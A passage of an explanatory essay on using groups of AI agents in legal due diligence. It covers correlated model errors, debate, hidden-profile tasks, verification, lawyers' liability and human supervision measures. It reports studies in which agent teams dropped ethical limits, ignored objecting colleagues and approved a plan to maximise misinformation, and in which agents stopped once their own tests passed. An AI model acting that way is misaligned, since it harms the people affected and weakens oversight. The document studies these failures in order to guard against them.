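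### What a second check adds

Two checks are independent if one checker is no more likely to miss an error because the other has missed it. Suppose a data room contains 100 change-of-control clauses, and each of two agents misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, the second agent finds nine of the ten clauses the first missed, so only one gets past both. If they miss the same clauses, all ten get past both.

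Most real cases fall in between. If each agent misses a share p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means the agents' errors are independent, and 1 means they are identical. If each agent has a 10% chance of missing a clause (p = 0.1) and the correlation between their errors is 0.56 (ρ = 0.56), both will miss about six of 100 clauses.

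The figure of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better, for 400 pairs of answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges,

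n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which gives 1.4 for these three. Choosing between answers is a different task from finding clauses, so a firm's own agents might share more or fewer of their mistakes.

### Copies of one model

Agents built on the same model differ only in their instructions, their tools and what they have read, so they can make the same choices. The 18 of 30 game-building agents that picked the same name for their work are one example. In a writing workshop that Anthropic ran, agents could choose any subject, but agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a group had to create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, although they could have warned each other.

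Duplicate titles do no harm, but copies of a model might also read an ambiguous clause the same way or skip the same appendix. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than in its experiments, because they will have different background information and won't all be Claude. That applies less to a contract review, where a firm deliberately gives every agent the same instructions.

### Models from different companies

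Using models from different companies does not fully solve this problem, because their errors overlap too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

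The pattern also appears in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The vote counted weak and strong models equally, which a firm wouldn't do, and the models had no access to legal sources.

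Unanimous panels can also be wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy who all agreed would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and those people were often divided. But the nine models also counted as only about two independent judges in a separate test, which asked them to choose the better answer.

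Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's judgments more independent, but this doesn't help if the weak models make too many mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small, openly published models to six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

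### Debate

In a debate, agents read each other's answers and revise their own. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with three small open models. Three copies of each model debated for three rounds, while other copies reconsidered their answers equally often without seeing anyone else's. For two of the models, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers, and for the third there was no clear gain. Debate also led to more unanimous wrong answers than separate reconsideration, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. After twelve rounds, on questions where the copies had first disagreed, three debating agents were worth barely more than one independent voter.

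The written arguments may not explain why an agent changed its mind. The researchers interrupted agents right after they read the others' messages and made them answer immediately. With one model, 65% of the agents that later changed their answer had already settled on the new one before writing any reasoning. A partner who reads the transcript could therefore find a persuasive argument that had little effect on the decision.

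Agents with the right answer often abandon it. In one *SLMJury* (2026) test using three copies of a small model, the correct agent abandoned its answer in 35–40% of the cases where the agents initially disagreed. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that promising agents a reward for correct answers did not significantly reduce such reversals, which in many cases became more common.

Debate can help when it overturns a wrong majority. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), such reversals were uncommon but contributed more to accuracy than any other kind of change. Batra and colleagues found that when groups started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous, they adopted the majority's original answer in 73–83% of cases. A law firm should save each agent's first answer before discussion begins, because disagreement among those answers shows which contracts a lawyer should read.

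### The hidden-profile task

The agents described so far all had the same information. In a hidden-profile task, each member of a group holds a fact that the others lack, and the group needs all of them to choose correctly. The facts that everyone shares point to the wrong choice. The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the task in 1985 to study human groups. According to *Consilience* (2026), a later review of such studies found that groups spent much more time on what everybody already knew than on what only one member knew.

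*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives the example of four agents choosing where to send people in an emergency. The facts they all have favour a town reached by a tunnel or a city reached by a bridge. But one agent knows that the river is nearly up to the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. The agents must combine these facts to see that everyone should go to a nearby hill.

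In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other Claude models did so only 17–36% of the time, worse than the 50% expected by chance, because the shared facts favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

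Li and colleagues found a similar gap with 15 older models, which averaged 30.1% in groups and 80.7% when one agent had all the facts. People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, still well below the 60.4% scored by people who had all the facts from the start. Larger groups of agents did worse. With GPT-4.1, discussion improved accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven.

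### What only the tax adviser's agent knows

Suppose the buyer in the invented acquisition now plans to purchase the smaller company's assets. All three agents know that revenue is growing and that the largest customer has agreed to the transfer of its contract. They have to recommend either signing on Friday or waiting for the customer to promise to stay. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't.

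| Agent | Fact that only this agent has | What it suggests by itself |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Law firm's | The customer can terminate if the company's ownership changes | No problem, since the buyer is purchasing assets |
| Buyer's | The customer recently complained about late deliveries | A routine matter for the sales team |
| Tax adviser's | Purchasing the assets would create an unaffordable tax bill | The buyer should purchase shares instead |

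The tax fact makes the ownership clause decisive because, if the buyer has to purchase shares, the company's ownership will change and an unhappy customer will be free to leave. The agents should therefore recommend waiting. But the tax adviser's agent has never seen the clause and may decide the tax fact can wait until after Friday, and the law firm's agent has no reason to ask about tax.

Even if the tax adviser's agent speaks up, the others may not give its view enough weight. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams did 6.3–41.1% worse than their best member, even when told who that was, because they tended to seek a compromise. A compromise between buying shares and buying assets would make little sense here.

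Li and colleagues tested several remedies. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their accuracy only to 47%. When the researchers added all of each agent's facts to its first message, accuracy on a larger set of tasks rose from 4% to 93%, so the agents could evidently combine the facts once they had them. On the same tasks, accuracy reached 80% with a short procedure that didn't require full disclosure. In each of two rounds, every agent had to state one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted.

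This procedure would suit the acquisition well. The tax adviser's agent wouldn't need to know about the ownership clause. If asked why the current plan might be wrong, it could mention the tax bill, and the law firm's agent could then connect the bill to the clause. Confidentiality would also be easier to maintain than with full disclosure, since each agent could choose a fact it is allowed to reveal.

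Appointing one agent to disagree is less dependable. A single dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

### An unreliable source

Agents also need to recognize when a source is unreliable. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any of them might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar by noticing contradictions. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

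In a deal room, the unreliable scout might be a summary of customer relations written by the seller. The buyer's agents can test it only if they have an overlapping source, such as the customer's emails. Agreement among three agents that all rely on the summary doesn't make it more reliable.

Making agents generally more suspicious would help with the lying scout but make it harder for the tax adviser's agent to persuade the others. Anthropic points out that people solve this problem partly through institutions. Courts, for example, give less weight to a witness with something to gain but still protect a lone witness.

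A record of past accuracy could help agents decide whom to believe. Batra and colleagues told three models that a message came from either a professor or a member of the public, and that this person had a good or poor record on similar questions. All three gave more weight to the record than to the title. But the record was only a phrase in the prompt, and a seller's agent could write one for itself. A firm that wants its agents to use such records should compile them from checked work.

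### One agent works, another checks

Anthropic recommends a "Doer-Verifier" arrangement, in which one agent does a task and another checks it. How much this helps depends partly on who the checker is. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured the gain from checking as

share of approved answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

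If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the checker approves are right, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when a model from a different family checked them. Stronger models were also more likely to approve wrong answers that they or a closely related model had written. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic.

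This seems to conflict with the finding that judges from different companies share as many errors as judges from the same company. One possible explanation is that models favour reasoning that resembles their own. A checker from another model family would avoid that bias but could still have the same gaps in knowledge as the model it checks.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of them. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come as much from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer as from its being a different model. Having Claude review the work in a fresh session, without the conversation in which it wrote it,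 made no significant difference. The result needs repeating because Song worked alone and had to exclude some records of doubtful origin.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 whether finished code was correct. The models were right 53% of the time, little better than guessing.

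A model's confidence ratings can still be useful for sorting work. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small Qwen model rated its own answers to science questions. Of the 80% of answers it rated highest, 27% were wrong, compared with only 12% of the top half. Another model of similar size gave ratings that were a poor guide to which of its answers were right. A firm that has tested its checker could use the ratings to decide which contracts a lawyer reads first, but a high rating alone shouldn't exempt an important contract from a lawyer's review.

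### Checks that don't rely on a model's opinion

Some checks compare an agent's work with something outside any model. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models series of 20 programming requests, in which each request built on the code from the one before. On their own, the agents completed 51% of the series. They tended to stop when their own tests passed, and the next request failed about twice as often if it built on faulty code. When an agent's code failed a hidden test based on the original developers' own, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. This raised completion to 59%. Some repairs broke other parts of the code, so a firm should repeat its checks after every correction.

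Contracts don't come with hidden tests, but a firm can check many of an agent's claims against a source.

| Agent's claim | Check against a source | What a lawyer still has to judge |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A court decision supports the argument | Open the decision and find the cited passage | Whether it supports the argument and is still good law |
| A contract contains a clause | Compare the quotation with the signed contract | What the clause means |
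| A customer provides 31% of revenue | Recalculate the figure from the accounts | Whether the accounts are reliable |
| The review covers every contract | Match the table's rows to the files in the data room | Whether the agent read each contract properly |

Opening the cited decision is quick, but lawyers and judges in several countries have not done it, and courts have sanctioned some of the lawyers. In the Colombian study, models worked from memory, and only about half of the laws and other rules they cited were correct. The rest were either the wrong rule or didn't exist. Giving a model access to legal sources should help, but Manrique and colleagues cite an earlier study in which commercial research tools with such access still answered 17–33% of questions incorrectly.

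None of these checks finds a clause that every agent overlooked. To estimate how many there are, a lawyer could read a random sample of contracts without seeing the agents' results. Suppose the sample contains 50 change-of-control clauses, and each of two agents misses five, four of which are the same. The second agent found only one of the five that the first missed, so the firm would probably gain more by paying a lawyer to read the largest customers' contracts than by adding a third agent. The estimate is rough because it is based on so few misses, but it comes from the firm's own contracts.

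## Who is responsible for what the agents do

If every agent overlooks a change-of-control clause, and the contract isn't in the sample that a lawyer reads, the buyer may pay for a customer it is about to lose. The buyer will then want to know what went wrong and who will cover the loss. When agents from three organisations shared the work, finding out what went wrong may not settle who is liable.

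### One missed clause

Being responsible for a loss can mean at least four things. A person or an agent causes a loss if it wouldn't have happened without something they did or failed to do. Someone can explain the loss if they can trace how it happened. Someone is answerable for it if another person is entitled to demand an account from them and judge whether it is good enough. And someone is liable for it if the law makes them pay or penalizes them.

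In the invented acquisition, suppose the tax adviser first recommends buying the smaller company's assets, and its agent records this in a note that all three parties' agents can read. The law firm's agent reads the note and moves the largest customer's change-of-control clause from the issues list to an appendix, since the clause applies only if the company changes owners. The partner approves the list. Two weeks later, the tax adviser decides that buying the shares would be better. Its agent tells the buyer's agent, which adjusts the price, but neither corrects the note. Another team at the law firm drafts the share purchase, nobody reopens the list, and the customer terminates its contract a month after the sale.

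| Sense of "responsible" | Who it covers here |
| :--- | :--- |
| Caused the loss | All three agents, the tax adviser and the lawyers, since any of them could have brought the clause back to light |
| Can explain it | Nobody alone, because each party's log covers only its own agent |
| Answerable for it | The partner for the list, and the tax adviser for not announcing the change |
| Liable for it | The law firm and perhaps the tax adviser, if a court finds that they were careless |

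A software engineer who can read the logs might give the best explanation, although she had no part in the deal and owes the buyer nothing. She would need all three logs, and the parties may refuse to hand over privileged entries. The partner may not know why the agent moved the clause, but the buyer can still demand an account from her. Her firm could be liable even if she did nothing wrong herself, for instance because the second team should have reopened the list. The agents contributed to the loss but can't be liable for it, because they can't own money or hold a licence to practise.

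Deals often change course like this. In *Rethinking Human – AI Agent Collaboration for the Knowledge Worker*, Ma and Mandal argue that agents following a plan fixed at the start of an acquisition would misjudge new information, because they wouldn't know how it had changed the lawyer's aims. They recommend that lawyers and agents revisit the plan before each milestone and whenever something important comes up. The switch to a share purchase would be a reason to revisit it. If the firm names a person to lead that discussion, it also settles who is responsible for the list afterwards.

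### The duties of American lawyers

The American Bar Association's model rules, which states adopt in their own versions, make lawyers responsible for much that they don't do themselves. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which is the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs. Under an official comment to the rule, lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.

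Rule 5.1 requires partners and managers to make reasonable efforts to put measures in place that keep their firm's lawyers within the rules. It also requires anyone who directly supervises a lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyer complies. Rule 5.3 sets similar duties for supervising people who aren't lawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors. Under both rules, a supervisor is also responsible for someone else's breach if she ordered or knowingly approved it, or if she learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing.

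In July 2024, the association applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* lists main themes that include supervision, competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, candour towards courts and reasonable fees. A lawyer who relies on a tool's output without checking it as much as the tool and task require could breach Rule 1.1. Managers must set clear policies on how their firm may use AI.

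Attorney AI Tools' *ABA Formal Opinion 512 Explained* claims that the opinion treats generative AI as "nonlawyer assistance" under Rule 5.3, so a lawyer would have to supervise the software much as she would a paralegal. The opinion could also mean that supervisors must oversee the people who use the tools. Both readings usually require the same review of a draft. They differ when an agent runs on a schedule, like the weekly data-room watcher in Anthropic's plugin, because nobody is using it when it runs. Under the second reading, the firm would first have to decide who counts as its user.

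The opinion is about generative AI in general, as are most court rules on AI. O'Grady and O'Grady (2025), in *Agentic Workflows in the Practice of Law*, would probably see little need for separate rules on agents. They define an agent as any tool that uses a language model to complete a task, and they remark that an "autonomous" agent may differ from a drafting tool only in its ability to press send. That ability matters a great deal for supervision, because a lawyer can correct a draft before it leaves the firm but can only limit the damage once an agent has sent it to the seller.

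### The English position

The leading English judgment is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases of actual or suspected reliance on unchecked AI research. In one, a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI tools. The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they would if a trainee had done the work. Under the solicitors' code of conduct, solicitors also remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf.

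The court also said that the people who run firms and barristers' chambers must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone providing legal services there understands their duties when using AI. In future cases of this kind, the court may ask whether they did so. A managing partner who has never seen a document may therefore have to account for the training of the person who wrote it.

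A lawyer's liability depends partly on what she knew. She commits contempt of court only if she knows that the material she submits is false or has no honest belief that it is true, so carelessness isn't enough. But a careless lawyer may have to pay the costs that her mistake caused the other side, and the court will probably refer her to her regulator if she cited cases that don't exist. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that two lawyers who had cited fictitious cases did not face contempt proceedings. Ahmed and Akhter write in *Managing AI at the coalface* that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on court procedure, has since set up a working group to consider changes to the rules on AI in court documents.

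The duty to check research applies to advice on acquisitions as well as to litigation. It is easier to follow for legal citations, because a lawyer can look up a judgment in an official database but has no similar way to check whether the tax adviser has changed its advice.

### Lacey v. State Farm

The clearest case of an AI error passing from one firm to another is *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025). Lawyers from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jackie Lacey in a suit against her insurer, State Farm. The federal court in Los Angeles had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to settle a dispute over privileged documents, and he asked both sides for short briefs.

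Trent Copeland of Ellis George, who was busy preparing for a trial, used three AI tools (CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini) to prepare an outline, which he emailed to K&L Gates on 9 April. Five days later, the team filed a brief that included citations from the outline. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist.

The lawyers' sworn statements show how each of them came to rely on somebody else:

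| Lawyer | What he did | What he assumed |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Trent Copeland, partner at Ellis George and the team's most senior lawyer | Sent the outline without mentioning AI, and later took charge of filing | Somebody had checked the citations before filing |
| Keian Vahedy, associate at K&L Gates | Drafted the brief and checked the cases he had found himself | Copeland's citations had already gone through a check |
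| Ryan Keech, partner at K&L Gates | Made general comments on the draft | The final preparation would include a check |

Wilner noticed the problem himself when he went to read some of the cited cases, which he had found persuasive, and could not find two of the citations as the brief gave them. He emailed the lawyers, who refiled the brief the same day without those two but with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. Vahedy's covering email said that the team had included the two citations inadvertently. Wilner considered the refiling perhaps the worst part of the episode, because by then the lawyers knew that something was wrong with their research.

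Wilner found that the lawyers had "collectively acted in a manner that was tantamount to bad faith". He struck out the briefs, refused Lacey's request for access to documents, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. Most of this covered his own fees, and $5,000 went towards State Farm's legal costs. The firms were jointly and severally liable, so State Farm could collect the full amount from either one. He imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer, because they had apologised and told the truth. Lacey paid nothing, but she lost the dispute over documents because of her lawyers' mistakes.

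Nobody ever fully explained the errors. Copeland did not know whether one of the tools had invented the citations or he had copied them incorrectly. Wilner did not need to know which to hold both firms liable, because anyone who looked up the cases would have found either kind of mistake.

K&L Gates's AI policy blocked lawyers without training from using specialist AI tools. Neither Keech nor Vahedy had access, and Vahedy had never used AI for legal research. The policy made no difference because the text arrived by email from a colleague they trusted. In a shared workspace, such material could come from any party's agent, so a firm also needs a rule for work it receives from others. An official comment on Rule 1.1 advises lawyers from different firms on the same matter to discuss who is responsible for what. In Lacey's case, asking who would check the citations might have prevented the problem.

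Some judges now require lawyers to disclose their use of AI. According to Law360's *Judges AI orders keep trickling in as fake citations persist*, José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, requires lawyers to identify which parts of a document AI generated and which tools they used, and to certify that they have checked every citation. The certification would probably have helped Lacey's lawyers more than the disclosure, because Keech could honestly have written that his firm had used no AI. Neither requirement is well suited to an agent that works in the background, such as one that selects which contracts a lawyer reads.

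A Nevada case from December 2025, *M.T. Real Estate v. Servis One*, shows the same problem inside one firm. A lawyer had cited five invalid authorities, some of them imaginary, and explained that his paralegal had used AI. Delegating the research didn't excuse him. The court struck out his briefs, ordered him to pay the other side's legal fees and send the decision to his client, and had the decision sent to the state bar.

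### If everyone did only a part

Philosophers have long worried that when many people contribute to a harm, nobody seems responsible for it. Applied to agents, the argument goes like this:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. When people and agents divide a task, each person controls only one part.
3. Some harms come from the way the parts combine, and nobody could foresee them from their own part.
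4. An agent can't be responsible, because it can't owe a duty, lose a licence or pay damages.
5. So nobody is responsible for these harms.

The third premise is plausible. In the purchase agreement, the edits to the Key Customer definition and to the condition were harmful only when combined. *Lacey* is a weaker example, because any of the lawyers could have found the false citations by looking them up. The fourth premise is true of today's law.

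The second premise leaves out whoever divided the task. Somebody at the law firm assigned one agent to edit definitions and another to edit conditions. That person controlled how the parts fitted together, even if they never read either clause.

The first premise may be true of moral blame, but professional rules work differently. In an American federal court, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments or that there is a respectable case for changing the law, even for paragraphs someone else wrote. Supervisors are answerable for how they supervised, and English solicitors are answerable for work that others do for them. So someone can be answerable for a harm even if nobody deserves the full blame for it. The argument proves less than it seems to because "responsible" changes meaning between the first premise and the conclusion.

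This reply works best inside one organisation. The law firm's partner supervises the firm's lawyers and its agent, but the buyer hired the tax adviser, and nobody at the firm can direct the adviser's staff. When the client has chosen the outside help, an official comment on Rule 5.3 suggests that the lawyer and the client agree on which of them will monitor it. If they never discuss this, the note about the deal's structure may go unsupervised.

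### When the lawyer couldn't have seen the fault

Suppose the smaller company runs its factory on cheap licensed software, and a clause in the licence ends it if the company changes owners. The clause is in a badly scanned appendix, and the agent misses it. The data room holds 2,000 contracts. At half an hour each, a lawyer would need 1,000 hours to read them all, so the partner reads the most important ones and a random sample of 100 others. The sample has about a 5% chance of including the licence.

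If the partner designed the review sensibly and the agent had performed well in earlier tests, she has probably made the reasonable efforts that Rule 5.3 requires. A negligence claim would probably fail too, because it depends on a lack of reasonable care. The professional rules would still require her to tell the buyer what happened and justify how she set up the review, but they don't ensure that anyone compensates the buyer, who would bear the loss.

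The same can happen when a careful junior lawyer misses a clause. But the firm chose to use an agent partly because it was cheaper, and the agent may make the same mistake in every matter where the firm uses it. Both are reasons for the firm to accept more of the risk than it would for an occasional human mistake, although the law doesn't currently require it to.

The partner has a weaker excuse in the case of the outdated note. She could not have seen the tax adviser's new recommendation if it was in a folder closed to her firm. But she knew that the order of the issues list depended on the deal's structure, and somebody could have asked before the signing whether that structure had changed. Responsibility therefore cannot depend only on what a lawyer could see when she approved a document. If the firm set up the work so that nobody could notice a change, its managers made their mistake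 weeks earlier, and both Rule 5.1 and the High Court's warning to firm leaders apply to them.

Taken too far, this would make the lawyer responsible for everything, since almost any error looks preventable in hindsight. The tax adviser and the software companies might then take less care, because they could expect the partner who approved the work to be held responsible for their mistakes.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

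Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that a team of agents may behave worse than the same agents do alone. A lawyer who has tested only a single agent therefore may not know how a team will behave. "Aligned" here means that an agent keeps to the principles its developer has published for it. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

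In the study, single agents and teams of agents running the same model worked on 12 tasks. In ten of them, the agents acted as business consultants and wrote a proposal for a client, such as how a regional bank could increase its profits. Each of these tasks was modelled on a case in which an American federal agency had taken action against a company. The agents in a team had roles such as research director or cost specialist and emailed each other. In the other two tasks, teams of agents worked as programmers. One task was to build a system that recommends news articles, where false stories attracted more readers. The other was to build a system that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), where treatment was expensive.

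Another language model graded the proposals for business value and ethics. For ethics, it used a rubric adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A program measured the software's results, such as the share of recommended articles that were false and the share of sepsis cases missed. The table shows how far teams differed from single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Business score, Opus 4.5 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
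| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News articles | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

Teams of Opus 4.1 agents got better business results than single agents but behaved less ethically in all three settings. In consulting, part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But about 78% of the gap remained when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical, scoring them 0.38, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

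The researchers read the agents' messages and suggest two causes. When a manager agent divided the work, it often passed on the task without the ethical limits, so an agent working on financial projections never considered who might get hurt. Agents that objected also had little effect. In the consulting teams, colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one news run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, although it had itself developed a more balanced method. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. Shen and colleagues compare this to the diffusion of responsibility that psychologists have observed in groups of people. Lacey's lawyers are an example, since each assumed that another had done the checking.

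The results don't apply to every model. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents nearly disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks, as did the teams' business advantage. In the news task, single agents and teams both became more cautious by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. Two GPT models showed no general gap, but one scored low on ethics even when working alone, and the other had trouble following the format for sending emails. The tasks deliberately set profit against ethics, so they can't show how often teams misbehave in ordinary work. The human raters were crowdworkers with no special training in ethics.

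None of the tasks involved legal work, but a lead agent could lose a lawyer's instruction in the same way. A partner might tell it to flag anything in a set of contracts that could make a major customer leave. If it then asks its workers only to list termination dates, each worker can do its job correctly and still miss clauses the partner wanted flagged. The partner could have caught this by reading the lead's instructions to the workers, which are much shorter than the contracts. That makes it harder for her to argue later that she couldn't have seen the fault.

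O'Grady and O'Grady propose an agent that acts as a firm's ethics counsel. It would follow every step of a matter and warn the lawyers about problems such as conflicts between clients. In their main example, a lawyer preparing an asylum case forgets to send some documents in time for the hearing, and the agent would have reminded him. This could help, but the experiments with consulting teams suggest that the ethics agent should send its warnings to a person, since other agents may stop including it.

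### What contracts can and can't shift

The client, the firm and the vendor can settle many of these questions in advance. National Law Review's *Agentic AI's Next Iteration* (2026) advises businesses that use agents from several vendors to agree on what the agents may do, which data they may share, which decisions need a person, and how to divide liability. It also recommends recording every action so that the parties can trace it to a particular agent. For the deal room, the parties could name one document that sets out the current structure of the deal and require the tax adviser to tell a named lawyer about any change. They could also agree to show each other the relevant parts of their logs after a loss, except privileged entries.

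A contract can shift the cost of a mistake to another party, but it can't remove a lawyer's professional duties. If a vendor promises that its agent will find every change-of-control clause, the firm may be able to claim damages when the agent misses one. The firm still has to supervise the work, and a vendor's guarantee won't excuse a false citation in court. The firm may also recover little, because software companies commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees, which could be a small fraction of the loss on an acquisition.

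Lawyers also face limits on what they can ask of clients. Under Model Rule 1.8, a lawyer may not have a client waive malpractice claims in advance unless the client has independent counsel for that agreement. The buyer's general counsel could probably fill that role, but an individual client like Lacey would need to hire another lawyer. A firm has more freedom to limit the scope of its work. It could agree to read only contracts above a certain value, if the limit is reasonable and the client understands the risk. The firm would then not review the cheap software licence, and the buyer would know that nobody had read it.

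When several advisers are at fault, one adviser's contract can increase what another has to pay. Suppose the buyer loses £10 million because of the outdated note, and an English court finds the law firm 50% at fault, the tax adviser 30% and the buyer itself 20%. The buyer can recover £8 million, its loss less its own share, and may claim all of it from the law firm. The firm can then claim a £3 million contribution from the tax adviser. But if the tax adviser's contract with the buyer caps its liability at £1 million, the firm can recover no more than that, and pays £7 million instead of £5 million.

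The firm could avoid this with a clause that limits its liability to its own share of the fault. The buyer would then get £5 million from the firm and £1 million from the tax adviser, and would bear the remaining £2 million itself. The buyer should therefore compare the two contracts before signing either. Its advisers may never do this for it, because each normally sees only its own contract.

Contracts also don't bind people who haven't signed them. In 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser agent had been shopping on Amazon's site for users. According to National Law Review, Amazon alleged that the agent broke the site's terms of service and disguised its activity as human browsing. Perplexity's agreements with its users didn't bind Amazon, which had its own terms. The seller's data room will also have terms, which may forbid automated access or require agents to identify themselves.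 If the buyer's agent breaks them, the seller could shut out the buyer's whole team in the middle of the review, even if the buyer's contract with its vendor makes the vendor pay for any breach.

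## How people can supervise a group of agents

A contract can make someone pay for an agent's mistake, but the buyer would rather have kept its largest customer than be compensated for losing it. Lawyers have a professional duty to try to catch such mistakes before the deal is signed. A lawyer can read everything one agent produces, but with twenty agents she has to choose what to read and needs some way to control the work she doesn't read.

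A person supervises agents effectively if she can see what matters, understand it in time, and stop or reverse it. In the case of the outdated note, the partner never saw that the tax adviser had switched to recommending a purchase of shares. If the adviser had instead put a 40-page memo in the deal room an hour before the signing, the partner could have seen the change, but she probably wouldn't have worked out in time what it meant for the issues list. And if she had worked it out on a flight while a colleague released the signed pages, she couldn't have stopped the deal. Whoever understands the problem needs the power to stop it, or a quick way to reach someone who can.

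### Five common measures

| Measure | Can a person see what matters? | Can she understand it in time? | Can she stop or reverse it? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Approval before an action | She sees the action, but often not what led to it | Only if she has time to read | Yes, before any harm |
| Sampling afterwards | Only in the items she samples | Usually too late for those items | Only if the action is reversible |
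| Audit log | Mostly, if the log is complete | Rarely, without good search tools | No |
| Spending and action limits | Only if a blocked action sends an alert | The limit works without her | Yes, but only for what software can count or recognise |
| Revoking an agent's identity | No | Only if something else alerts her | Stops further access but reverses nothing |

Approval gives a person the most control, because the agent has to wait for her. But a partner who approves an issues list for the client sees only the finished list, so she may not learn that an agent moved one clause to an appendix because of a note about tax.

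Sampling lets a lawyer spend an hour on one item instead of two minutes. It works well for finding repeated mistakes, such as an agent misreading the same kind of clause in contract after contract. But if she finds a mistake in an email that an agent sent to the seller yesterday, she can't take the email back.

An audit log records what each person and agent read, changed, sent or approved, and when. Sampling and investigations both depend on it, but it can prevent problems only if someone reads it.

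Limits work even when nobody is watching, but a limit on each agent doesn't limit the group. If each of twenty agents may send the seller five emails a day, the seller could get 100. Limits also don't reliably reflect how important an action is. Deleting one sentence from the purchase agreement could cost far more than any payment an agent is allowed to make.

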